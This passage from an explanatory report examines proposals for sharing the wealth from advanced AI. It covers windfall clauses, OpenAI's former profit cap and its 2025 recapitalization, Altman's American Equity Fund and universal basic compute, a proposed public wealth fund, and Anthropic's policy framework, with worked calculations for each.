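Companies may instead have to decide before they know who is ahead. Bova and colleagues looked at two companies with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2. Without a clause, the risk of disaster is about 23 percent, and both companies gain by pledging the whole prize if their donation enmity is below about 0.42. With five companies, the risk without a clause rises to about 45 percent and the donation enmity limit to about 0.67. Because that limit is above 0.5, the companies would sign even if they disliked the donations somewhat more than a rival's victory.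 In general, companies are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous.

These results depend on several strong assumptions. In the model, there is only one winner, a disaster destroys everything for everyone, and no company can earn a windfall without risking a disaster. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so one company can block it by refusing. The model also assumes that the winner will pay.

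The size of the pledge matters too. A company whose profits equal 10 percent of gross world product would give away about 18 percent of them under the illustrative formula. In the two-company example, with a donation enmity of 0.4, a pledge of that size reduces the risk of disaster only from 23 to 20 percent. It also leaves the companies very slightly worse off than they would be with no clause.

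Bova and colleagues conclude that companies would rarely want to withdraw once they learned who was ahead, but in their own example the leader often would. If donation enmity is 0.4, a leader that has pledged the whole prize gets 0.6. Without the clause, it would get more than 0.6 whenever its lead is above 0.3, which happens about 72 percent of the time. A court would therefore often have to hold the leader to an early promise.

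*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models rivals deciding when to release AGI, also finds that sharing the prize makes a race safer. If the rivals split the prize equally, neither has a reason to release early just to beat the other. But a windfall clause pays a distributor, not the losing company, so the loser benefits only to the extent that it values what the distributor does with the money.

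### What if the chief executive controlled the money?

A windfall clause could make the AI race more dangerous if the winner decided where the donations went. Nobody had proposed this arrangement, but Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, predicted that it would happen in practice. Suppose a founder owns 10 percent of a company and a clause takes half of its profits. The founder's own share falls from 10 percent of the profits to 5 percent, but the founder also gets to direct the half taken by the clause to charitable causes. The founder couldn't spend that money on personal luxuries, but very rich people often care more about political causes, and Larks thought that many of those would qualify as benefiting humanity.

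Larks argued that this would concentrate wealth, since the money would otherwise go to all shareholders, including ordinary people with pension and index funds. Larks also argued that it would give chief executives more reason to race, because the winner would control a huge fund and spend trillions on causes the others might hate.

In the Bova model, a windfall clause can make disaster more likely if winners and losers value the donations differently. Suppose the winner values the donations as much as money it keeps, while the loser considers them 80 percent as bad as a disaster. If the companies pledge half the prize and the leader is ahead by 0.25, the chance of avoiding disaster falls from 50 percent without a clause to about 38 percent with one.

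A commenter replied that under the 2020 report's proposal, the money would go to a trust outside the company's control. Larks answered that no company had yet set up a binding trust of this kind, and that managers would have a lot of say in designing one. Larks also didn't expect much help from boards of directors, since founders often have extra votes or fill the board with friends. Larks suggested naming the recipients in advance. If every company named the same ones, the winner would have no fund to control and the losers would have less to fear.

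Pollard and Grantham-Philips reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's new fund will not pay for lobbying or political giving, which rules out some of the spending Larks feared.

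## What became of OpenAI's cap on investors' profits?

In 2019, OpenAI adopted a capped-profit structure under which profits above the cap would go to a nonprofit, somewhat like a windfall clause. OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025 and gave the nonprofit ordinary shares instead.

### How the cap worked

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab funded by donations. It came to think that advanced AI would need far more computing power than donors would pay for. According to OpenAI (2024), it estimated in 2019 that building AGI would cost about $10 billion.

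The nonprofit therefore set up a company, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. In TechCrunch's example, someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap after earning $1 billion. If that stake earned $5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $4 billion. The first round raised a little over $100 million, so its investors could have earned a little over $10 billion in total.

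The nonprofit's board also controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and those directors could not vote on decisions, such as payouts, where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors signed agreements that put OpenAI's charter, its statement of principles, ahead of their returns, even if that meant losing their entire investment. They had given up part of the income from a very successful company and had almost no control over it.

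Altman explained the cap in an interview soon afterwards. He said that if OpenAI succeeded, it might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything anyone could ever reach, and that no single group of investors should have that. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI committed "legally and personally" to its mission, but said it might change the details of its structure as the world changed.

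### How the caps changed before 2025

The cap of 100 times the investment applied only to the first round. OpenAI negotiated each later cap with the investor and expected the caps to fall as the risk of failure fell. Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019, was not part of the first round, according to Fortune (2019).

The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* collects later information about the cap. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in single digits, apparently for new investors. In 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that the caps would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. OpenAI had not acknowledged this change when the post appeared.

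If those reports are right, the limit had already become much weaker. A cap of 100 times the original investment would rise to about 250 times after five years, 620 times after ten and 3,800 times after twenty. Investors who had not yet reached their caps would do so only if their returns grew faster than 20 percent a year.

### The 2025 recapitalization

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The new corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would hold some of its shares and do charitable work in areas such as health and education.

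Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues (2025), in *Not for Private Gain*, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop this plan. The signatories included former OpenAI employees, law professors and Nobel laureates. They wanted the nonprofit to keep control and the caps to stay.

They got the first of these but not the second. In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control, but that everyone would hold ordinary stock. It completed the recapitalization, a rearrangement of who holds which claims on the company, on October 28. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the shares at that date:

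| Holder | Share of the company | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit) | 26% | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the price is above that level, the more shares the Foundation gets. Passing that level would require average growth of about 17 percent a year and would make the company worth more than $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same.

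OpenAI did not disclose how many shares the warrant could provide, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out. OpenAI said the Foundation was positioned to be the largest single long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success. That could be true even if the warrant were small, because the Foundation would only have to pass Microsoft's 27 percent stake.

The Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time, but at the closing nearly the same people sat on both boards. Only Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sat on the Foundation's board and had no vote on the company's. OpenAI promised that a second director would do the same within a year. Delaware's attorney general also secured a rule that the company's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security. The safety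 committee can halt the release of a model.

The deal also changed Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology, which would have ended under the old contract once OpenAI declared that it had AGI. The new contract gives Microsoft access until 2032, including to any AGI OpenAI builds, according to Fortune.

### New investors, a delayed listing and a lawsuit

OpenAI raised far more money after the change than it had once thought AGI would cost. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that it had completed a $122 billion round by the end of March 2026. Amazon's share was $50 billion, of which $35 billion depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone.

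Issuing new shares reduces existing shareholders' percentages. If the $852 billion includes all the new money, the new investors own about 14 percent of the company. The Foundation's 26 percent would then shrink to about 22 percent, worth about $190 billion, assuming nothing else changed its stake. If OpenAI issued new shares to the US government, to which it has offered a stake, the Foundation's percentage would shrink further.

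A stock market listing would probably bring in more shareholders. OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for one in June (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, citing the work needed on safety and alignment (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). He said the window had moved to 2027 (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026).

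Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, had sued OpenAI and Altman for turning a charity into a business. A jury in Oakland rejected the claims in May 2026 because Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, Fortune (2026) reported. The jury was advisory, according to DW, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the case. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken its obligations as a charity. Musk said he would appeal, according to The Decoder (2026).

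### Would the nonprofit have received more under the cap?

A simplified calculation shows what the nonprofit exchanged. Let V be everything the company ever pays to its owners, and K the most that investors and employees could receive under all their caps together. If they are paid first, the nonprofit gets

- under the cap: V − K, or nothing if V is less than K
- with 26 percent of the shares: 0.26 × V

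The two are equal when V = K / 0.74. OpenAI never published K, so suppose it is $1 trillion. The nonprofit then does better under the cap once the company's lifetime value passes about $1.35 trillion:

| Lifetime value | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of shares |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
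| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The nonprofit gets more from the shares than from the cap if OpenAI does only fairly well, but at most $260 billion more. If OpenAI becomes enormously valuable, the cap would give the nonprofit trillions more than the shares, so even a small chance of that outcome can make the cap better on average. For example, if the company would end up worth either $500 billion or $10 trillion, the chance of $10 trillion would only have to be above about 2 percent.

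The result depends heavily on K, the total of the caps. If K were only $200 billion, the nonprofit would do better under the caps once the company's value passed $270 billion, well below its value at the recapitalization. But if K started at $1 trillion and rose by 20 percent a year, it would reach $6.2 trillion after ten years. The nonprofit would then get $3.8 trillion of a $10 trillion total, instead of the $9 trillion it would get if K stayed at $1 trillion. After fifteen years, K would exceed $15 trillion and the nonprofit would get none of the $10 trillion.

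The calculation also leaves out the warrant, which would add to the Foundation's shares at the high values where the cap most favored the nonprofit. But to match the cap's $9 trillion out of $10 trillion, the warrant would have to raise the Foundation's stake from 26 to 90 percent. Dilution would lower the stake, and at 22 percent the Foundation would get $2.2 trillion of the $10 trillion. New investors would have reduced the nonprofit's portion under the old structure too, because each new capped claim would have added to K.

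Microsoft's old contract entitled it to roughly 49 percent of OpenAI's profits, according to The Decoder. The calculation also doesn't model when or how Microsoft would have received that share.

The nonprofit can also get money sooner by selling shares now, whereas under the cap it might have waited decades for its first large payment. Money that arrives in 2026 can pay for research that would come too late if it were funded in 2050.

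Finally, the table assumes that the company would be worth the same under either structure. If the cap had kept OpenAI from raising money, the company might have fallen behind and earned much less. With K at $1 trillion, a capped company worth $3.6 trillion would give the nonprofit as much as an uncapped one worth $10 trillion. In that case, the nonprofit would have lost by keeping the cap only if the cap had reduced the company's value by more than 64%.

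### Why OpenAI dropped the cap

OpenAI's main reason for dropping the cap was its need to raise money. It wrote in December 2024 that investors wanted to back it but, for the amount of capital it now needed, required conventional shares. In May 2025 Altman put the need at hundreds of billions of dollars, and possibly trillions.

There is good evidence that investors pressed for the change. OpenAI said in a court filing, quoted by Hedley and colleagues, that recent investors had insisted on terms letting them withdraw from funding commitments, or get their money back with interest, if the company failed to simplify its structure. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI risked losing $20 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank if it missed a deadline at the end of 2025. This doesn't show that investors would have refused every cap. OpenAI could have offered looser ones, and by some reports it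 already had.

Altman also argued that the cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong AGI companies. Competition might keep any one company from earning trillions, but then a cap of 100 times their investment would rarely take effect, and investors would have little reason to want it removed.

The argument works better for the later, lower caps. Suppose an investor with a cap of six times bought in when OpenAI was worth $50 billion. The investor would have passed the cap by the time OpenAI was worth $500 billion, even without an AGI windfall. Such a cap limits the return on a successful but fairly ordinary investment, so investors would understandably resist it.

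The nonprofit's own finances gave OpenAI another reason. In *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The Foundation planned to spend an initial $25 billion on curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI's risks. If AGI causes harm while it is being developed, money that arrives only after investors have made large profits could come too late.

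So far the Foundation holds most of its wealth in equity. According to a New York Times report on its tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the nonprofit started 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with $140.2 billion in equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares. It awarded about $41 million in grants that year. Its commitments have grown since, and without the recapitalization it would have had few ways to pay for its $250 million program on AI and the economy.

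### The critics' case

In critics' view, OpenAI made a promise about extreme wealth and withdrew it as that wealth came closer. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that "binding legal commitments" capped profits for investors and employees, and that the nonprofit kept everything left over for the benefit of humanity. Nineteen months later, OpenAI announced that it needed a conventional structure. Its leaders had grown more confident of success in the meantime, and in January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

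OpenAI's valuation had also risen. It was $300 billion in April 2025, according to Hedley and colleagues. At that valuation, an investor who bought a stake when the company was worth $3 billion, and whose share never shrank, would have made a hundredfold gain on paper. The caps had cost early investors almost nothing when such a gain was unrealistic, but that was no longer true.

Hedley and colleagues warned that removing the caps might move a massive amount of wealth from humanity to shareholders. They also questioned the claim that the change would make the nonprofit rich. They pointed out that the nonprofit already had a right to everything above the caps, so its new shares would be payment for something it owned rather than a gift.

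Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the payment was fair. They would need to know both the total of the old caps and the size of the warrant, and OpenAI has published neither. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued, according to Transformer, that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company. OpenAI's board approved the terms unanimously after taking advice from independent financial advisers.

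Some critics also doubt that the Foundation can act independently of the company. The Chronicle of Philanthropy quotes Orson Aguilar, a leader of a coalition that monitors OpenAI, who asked whether it was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". The overlap between the boards gives some reason for this worry, since largely the same people oversaw the nonprofit's claim and the company that wanted to replace that claim. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were the main outside check. California's attorney general told Fortune that his office had secured concessions and would not oppose the plan in court, and Delaware's issued a statement of no objection.

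### What one case can show about voluntary limits

OpenAI's case shows one way a company might abandon a limit on its own profits, though a single case can't show how often this happens. Jan Leike had imagined a company spending a fortune on lawyers to escape an enormous payment. OpenAI instead removed its cap through a negotiated exchange, years before it would have owed the nonprofit a windfall, because it wanted new investors who did not accept the old terms. A windfall clause could come under the same pressure each time a signatory raised money.

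The windfall clause has some protection that OpenAI's cap lacked. Its illustrative rates would always leave a company more than half of its profits, so investors would have less reason to demand the clause's removal. An independent distributor would hold the right to the money, and the company's directors could not waive it. But the distributor might still agree to a deal like OpenAI's. If a company offered it shares worth $130 billion today in place of a distant claim that might never pay, the distributor's managers could sincerely believe that accepting would help more people. To survive such offers, the clause would need rules about when the distributor may sell its claim and who must approve the price.

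The case also does little to show that such limits are worthless. The nonprofit gave up the caps and received about a quarter of one of the world's most valuable companies, while keeping the power to appoint its directors. It could bargain for this because it had legal rights that investors wanted changed, and because two attorneys general had the power to object. Most AI companies did not begin as charities, so if one of them made a similar promise, no public official would automatically have the power to defend it.

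## How would founders' equity funds and compute grants work?

A windfall clause or a profit cap binds only the company that agrees to it. The heads of AI companies have also proposed plans that a government would run for its whole population. Most of these plans would give people shares, or the returns on shares, instead of a donation out of future profits.

### The American Equity Fund

Altman (2021) proposed the American Equity Fund in March 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He expected AI to push the price of many kinds of labor toward zero, which would shift power from workers to the owners of capital. He thought income taxes would work badly in such an economy, because many jobs would no longer create much economic value. He therefore wanted to tax the two assets that he expected to hold most of the wealth:

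- Companies above a certain valuation would hand over 2.5 percent of their market value each year, in shares.
- Owners of private land would pay 2.5 percent of its value each year, in dollars.

Every citizen over 18 would receive a yearly distribution of dollars and shares, and could spend the money on anything.

A company could pay this levy by issuing new shares, so it would not need cash. If it had 975 shares, it would issue 25 more to the fund, which would then hold 25 of 1,000. The existing shareholders would bear the cost. An investor who owned 10 percent of the company would own 9.75 percent afterward. If the company's value grew by 7 percent over the year, her stake would still gain about 4.3 percent. Altman wanted the rate to stay well below companies' average growth so that the levy would not stifle them.

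Altman preferred a levy on value to a tax on profits because companies can disguise profits, delay them or move them abroad, whereas every shareholder wants a high share price. The levy also avoids a weakness of the windfall clause, which raises less when several companies split a market. Altman's rate is flat, so five companies would owe as much as one company with the same total value, provided each exceeded a minimum valuation, which he didn't specify.

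Altman answered several objections. The levy could apply to any company that earned a certain percentage of its revenue in America, so that companies couldn't escape it by moving abroad. Private companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue could let the debt build up until they listed on a stock market, or eventually settle it in cash. A constitutional amendment could limit the range of rates, so that voters couldn't keep raising their own payments. He had no answer to what he called a larger problem, that companies might pay money out to shareholders instead of investing it. Money that leaves a company no longer counts toward its market value, so the levy wouldn't apply to it in later years.

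Altman also argued for private ownership. He wrote that "the best way to improve capitalism is to enable everyone to benefit from it" as an owner of shares. He said capitalism produces economic growth because it rewards people for investing, and he called some inequality critical. He described his new social contract as "a floor for everyone in exchange for a ceiling for no one", although OpenAI capped its investors' returns at the time.

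### Where the $13,500 comes from

Altman estimated that after a decade the fund would give each of 250 million American adults about $13,500 a year. His assumptions lead almost exactly to that number:

| | Companies | Private land |
|---|---|---|
| Value in 2021 | $50 trillion | $30 trillion |
| Value after doubling in ten years | $100 trillion | $60 trillion |
| Value after the tax lowers prices by 15% | $85 trillion | $51 trillion |
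| Yearly levy of 2.5% | $2.125 trillion | $1.275 trillion |
| Levy per adult | $8,500 | $5,100 |

Of the $13,600 total, only $5,100 would be cash. The other $8,500 would be shares, which people would have to sell before they could spend the money.

These amounts do not require an AI boom. They assume that company and land values double in ten years, which is growth of about 7.2 percent a year. Altman took that rate to be normal for American companies over the past century and somewhat fast for land. If neither grew in value, each adult would get $6,800. Altman also expected the money to buy more, because AI would make goods and services much cheaper.

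The timing of the levy does depend on AI. To soften the transition, Altman would phase it in, reaching the full rate only once GDP had grown by 50 percent. He noted that the economy had taken 13 years to grow that much before 2019. Growing that much in ten years would require growth of about 4.1 percent a year.

The assumed 15 percent fall in prices looks too small. Suppose a piece of land earns $5 a year in rent and buyers want a return of 5 percent, so they will pay $100 for it. With the tax they would pay about $67, a third less, because the tax would take $1.67 of the rent and leave $3.33, which is 5 percent of $67. Similar reasoning applies to a company whose shareholders expect to lose 2.5 percent of it every year. If land and shares both lost a third of their value, the payment would be about $10,700. Cuts in other taxes, which Altman hoped would follow, could offset some of the fall.

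Even $10,700 is far more than the about $49 a year per person that the windfall clause raised in O'Keefe and colleagues' example. Altman's fund would draw on all large companies and all private land, rather than one company's extraordinary profits, and it would share the money only among Americans. If it split its $3.4 trillion among 10 billion people, each would get $340.

### Would citizens end up owning the companies?

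Every year, the levy would leave earlier shareholders with 97.5 percent of what they had. If citizens sold nothing and companies issued no other shares, then after n years citizens would own this fraction of every company that paid:

1 − 0.975ⁿ

On paper, citizens could hold about 22 percent of the stock market after 10 years and just over half after 28 years. The 10-year figure is below 25 percent because each new issue also dilutes the shares that citizens already hold. Altman meant the tax to improve capitalism, but he did not mention that it could transfer most of the stock market to the public.

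In practice, many people would sell. Altman would forbid citizens to sell their future distributions or borrow against them, since some would otherwise trade a lifetime of payments for a single sum. But he proposed no limit on selling shares that people had already received. If citizens keep a fraction k of the shares they get each year and sell the rest immediately, they own k × (1 − 0.975ⁿ) of the companies, which can never exceed k:

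| Part of their shares that citizens keep | Owned after 10 years | After 28 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 22% | 51% | 72% |
| Half | 11% | 25% | 36% |
| A fifth | 4% | 10% | 14% |

The buyers would mostly be people with savings. Nathan Gardels notes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that the richest tenth of Americans already own 93 percent of all shares. People on low incomes would have the most reason to sell, so ownership could become concentrated again even though everyone received the same amount each year.

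A person who sells her shares still gets the full market price. For her, the fund works like a basic income that shareholders and landowners pay for. Only people who can afford to keep their shares become long-term owners.

### Universal basic compute

On the *All-In* podcast in May 2024, Altman wondered whether, instead of money, everyone might get a share of the computing capacity of GPT-7, an OpenAI model that did not yet exist. People could use their share, resell it, or donate it to someone doing cancer research, and would thereby own part of what AI produces. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People* has a transcript of his remarks. Altman had earlier backed a basic income experiment that, according to TechSpot, paid more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month.

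Altman gave no further detail, as TechSpot noted, so nobody can say how much compute each person would get. As a rough calculation, if 8 billion people today equally shared all the compute in Restrepo's estimate, leaving none for companies or governments, each would get about 1.25 × 10¹¹ operations per second. By his figures, that is between one 8-millionth and one 8,000th of the computing power of a human brain.

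A slice would be worth much more if compute grew enormously. In the simplest version of Restrepo's model, every unit of compute earns the same amount. If the public holds a fraction s of all compute, it receives this share of the economy's income:

s × Q / (Q + H)

Q is again the economy's compute, and H is the compute it would take to replicate all human work. Suppose the public holds one fifth of the economy's compute. When Q equals H, the public's compute earns 10 percent of all income and workers earn 50 percent. When Q is 99 times H, the public's compute earns 19.8 percent and workers earn 1 percent. A grant of compute could then replace wages as most people's main source of income, but only if it were a percentage of all compute. A fixed number of operations per person would become a smaller part of the economy as Q grew.

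Someone who held a slice of compute could decide what to run on it, whom to sell it to, and whether to pool it with other people's. She would have no vote for the company's directors and no say in how it trained its models, which requests they refused, or what it built next. She also couldn't move her slice elsewhere, because the chips would stay in the company's data centers. Her slice might not give her access to the best model, either. OpenAI's 2026 policy paper, which Gardels quotes, suggests that some systems may need safety controls and that people should be able to take part in the AI economy without access to the most powerful ones.

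Compute also expires, unlike a share. If nobody uses a processor for an hour, that hour of computing is lost. Chips also become obsolete within years, so someone would have to keep supplying new capacity. In his 2024 remarks, Altman did not say whether companies would donate it, governments would buy it, or the law would require companies to hand it over.

Someone who always sells her slice of universal basic compute in effect receives a cash payment that rises and falls with the price of computing. People who use their slices well could earn far more. The AI Corner's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman finally talked. 10 things matter* quotes Altman describing a future in which everybody feels ten times richer, but people who are good at using AI agents and amassing compute become trillionaires. Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, imagined that universal access to compute would create an extreme meritocracy.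 An equal allotment might therefore raise everyone's income but leave wealth very unequal, especially if a few buyers collected most of the slices.

### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund

In April 2026 OpenAI returned to the idea of sharing ownership through investments. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) introduced a paper of policy ideas that the company called "early and exploratory", including a Public Wealth Fund to give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. According to The Decoder, the paper acknowledged a risk that the gains would go mostly to a few "firms like OpenAI".

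The fund would invest for the long term in AI companies and the much larger group of companies that use AI, and it could pay the returns directly to citizens. Fortune (2026) described it as a national fund that AI companies would partly seed. OpenAI left policymakers and companies to work out how to seed it, and Gardels suggested the 2.5 percent levy Altman once proposed as one option. Tech Policy Press called OpenAI's paper a "policymercial" and the fund's mechanisms vague.

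Altman's 2021 plan would put shares in each citizen's own account, but the Public Wealth Fund would keep the shares and pay out what they earned. People couldn't sell their part of the fund to richer investors, so the public's stake could last as long as the fund did. But they would have less choice about when to get money. Someone who needed $5,000 for a medical bill would have to wait for the fund's next payment, while under Altman's plan she could sell shares.

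Investing beyond AI companies makes sense if competition keeps AI cheap, because much of the gain would then go to the companies that use it. But it would reduce the public's return if one AI company made enormous profits and the rest of the stock market did not keep up, which is the case Bostrom and the windfall report warn about.

OpenAI also offered research grants of up to $100,000, and up to $1 million in credits for using its models, to people working on these and related ideas. By June 2026 it had received more than 400 responses. The credits are a small grant of compute, and OpenAI chooses who gets them and what the models will do.

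### The offer of shares to the US government

Altman had already been discussing a way to start such a fund. In June 2026 NOTUS reported that he had privately suggested a government stake to Trump administration officials, and the *Wall Street Journal* and *Financial Times* confirmed it, according to Fortune (2026). Semafor reported that he had made the offer in 2025. He imagined a cross between the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend, and Trump Accounts, federal investment accounts for children.

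OpenAI would donate the shares, so taxpayers would not have to buy them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts the stake at 1 to 5 percent, while NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) puts it at 5 percent and adds that other leading American AI companies would contribute the same. Both figures are far below the 50 percent public stake that Senator Bernie Sanders wants, according to Cappelletti and Kim (2026).

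The offer is large for a company but small for a country. The table uses OpenAI's $852 billion valuation from its March funding round, Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation when it went public in November, and a US population of about 341 million:

| Donated shares | Value | Per resident, if paid out once | Per resident each year, at a 5% payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of OpenAI | $8.5 billion | $25 | $1.25 |
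| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $125 | $6 |
| 5% of OpenAI and 5% of Anthropic | $117.6 billion | $345 | $17 |

To pay every resident $1,000 a year on the same terms, the fund would need 5 percent of companies worth about $136 trillion in total. That is more than the $100 trillion that Altman expected all American companies to be worth by 2031, before any effect of his tax.

The fund might also struggle to pay the $6 at first. A stake produces cash only if the company pays dividends or the fund sells shares, and Fortune described these AI startups as massively unprofitable. Selling would become easier once OpenAI went public. The fund could instead hold its shares in case they became much more valuable, which is the outcome the plan is meant for.

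A single donation would also transfer much less over time than the American Equity Fund's levy. In two years, the levy would transfer about 4.9 percent of a company, nearly as much as OpenAI reportedly offered, and it would continue every year after that. New share issues would dilute OpenAI's one-time donation, just as they dilute the Foundation's stake.

Trump welcomed the general idea. According to Free Press Journal, he told reporters that the American public could become "a partner" of the AI companies. His administration had already acquired 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. But the government also reviews AI models for safety and national security. NBC Palm Springs reported that the White House had recently asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners it had approved. If the government owned shares in OpenAI, it would have a financial interest in releases it might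 need to delay.

No deal appears to have been announced as of December 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, the *Financial Times* reported in July that the talks were conceptual and at an early stage, and that any deal might need an act of Congress. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part. Free Press Journal reported that Anthropic was not discussing donating shares with the administration.

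### What Anthropic and its chief executive propose

Anthropic's leaders put more weight on taxes and on help for workers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could produce both extremely fast growth and extreme inequality. He thought that if AI permanently reduced the demand for human work, a large part of the workforce would probably need long-term income support. This could be a universal basic income, funded by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains, the profits from selling assets. He also mentioned universal capital accounts, which are investment accounts for everyone.

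A basic income of this kind redistributes income after markets have allocated it, while capital accounts are predistribution because they change who owns assets beforehand. Altman's 2021 plan combined the two by using a tax to hand out shares. Under Amodei's basic income, the owners of AI companies would pay more tax but keep all their shares.

Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework alongside the essay. It matches policies to the level of unemployment:

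| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Capital accounts, training grants, tax credits for companies that keep and retrain staff, and wage insurance for people who move to lower-paid jobs |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, payments to people whose insurance has run out, and possibly rules to slow the loss of jobs |
| Above historical peaks | Continued income support, along with new taxes and ways to share wealth that need more research |

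The capital accounts come closest to Altman's plan. The federal government already puts starting money into accounts for newborns. Anthropic would extend them to young adults and workers in occupations most exposed to AI, and eventually to all working-age adults. Holders could withdraw money to retrain or move. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its proposals, notes that existing accounts can hold only index funds, which track a broad set of shares. The framework would let policymakers fund the accounts with shares in AI companies too.

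These accounts grow slowly, so Anthropic wants them to start while unemployment is still low. At a return of 7 percent a year, a $1,000 account would grow to about $1,225 after 3 years and $3,380 after 18. According to the framework, the accounts could not make up for permanent job losses that came soon, and people would need other support as well.

Anthropic is more tentative about what to do if unemployment passes its historical peaks. It names a universal basic income, AI sovereign wealth funds and partial ownership for workers as possibilities, but says it is not yet ready to advocate specific policies. The money might come from higher taxes on capital gains or consumption, or from a levy on AI use, measured by revenue, compute or tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model processes). Anthropic says it is willing to pay its "fair share" but names no rate. Its immediate commitments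 were $200 million for research on economic policies and $150 million for an early-career fellowship program. The fund that received 5 percent of its shares came four months later.

Unemployment may be a poor signal for when to start sharing AI wealth. If total wages hold up as they do in Restrepo's model, most people could still have jobs while nearly all new income went to the owners of compute. Unemployment might then never reach the level at which Anthropic would consider a wealth fund. The framework partly allows for this because it also includes wages and labor's share of income among the measures governments should watch, but it doesn't set how far either must fall before the stronger measures begin.

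## Who would get income, and who would get control?

The table compares the five plans by who would receive income, who would vote, who could sell what they receive, and who would decide what the company builds.

| Plan | Who receives the income? | Who votes? | Who may sell? | Who decides what to build? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | A distributor, for people everywhere; shareholders keep the rest | Existing shareholders | The distributor, if the contract lets it sell its claim | The company's directors and managers |
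| OpenAI's cap (2019–2025) | Investors up to their caps, then the nonprofit | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit, which traded its claim for shares in 2025 | The company's managers, under the nonprofit's board |
| American Equity Fund | Every adult citizen | Existing shareholders, and citizens if their shares carry votes | Every citizen, once she has her shares | The company's directors and managers |
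| Universal basic compute | Everyone who uses or sells a slice | Existing shareholders | Every holder of a slice | Holders decide what to run, but the company decides which models exist |
| Public Wealth Fund | Citizens, through payouts | Existing shareholders, and the fund if its shares carry votes | The fund, but not individual citizens | The company's directors and managers |

OpenAI's cap is the only one of the five that came with control by people other than investors, in this case the nonprofit's board. But the public didn't elect that board, and its power didn't depend on the cap and continued after the cap ended.

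Whoever controls a company affects how much income there is to share. Suppose a company that signed the windfall clause is on course for profits of 2 percent of gross world product, and its managers spend half of that on extra research. Accountants usually treat research as a cost, so reported profits fall to 1 percent. Under the illustrative formula, the payment falls from 0.209 to 0.009 percent of gross world product, a drop of about 96 percent. Shareholders might not mind, since the research could make their shares more valuable. A distributor without votes could do little about it unless the managers had broken the contract.

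### The windfall report's answer

O'Keefe and colleagues raised the objection about control themselves. They wrote that someone might reasonably think all humans should have a say in the use of such a powerful tool, whereas their clause would leave AI in private hands. They said they were sympathetic, and accepted that this could worsen the imbalance of power between AI companies and everyone else. But they set the question aside, as O'Keefe had in his 2019 talk, because it needed its own legal, economic and philosophical study. They based their case on the more modest claim that people should share widely in what AI produces.

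If a company paid in shares instead of cash, O'Keefe and colleagues would make those shares non-voting for legal reasons. Under a 1986 Delaware decision, *Revlon*, directors who transfer control of a company must try to get the best price for its shareholders. A clause that gave a distributor a controlling stake would probably invite a court to apply this rule. Another rule bars selling control to a "looter", and a charity that planned to take assets out of the company might count as one.

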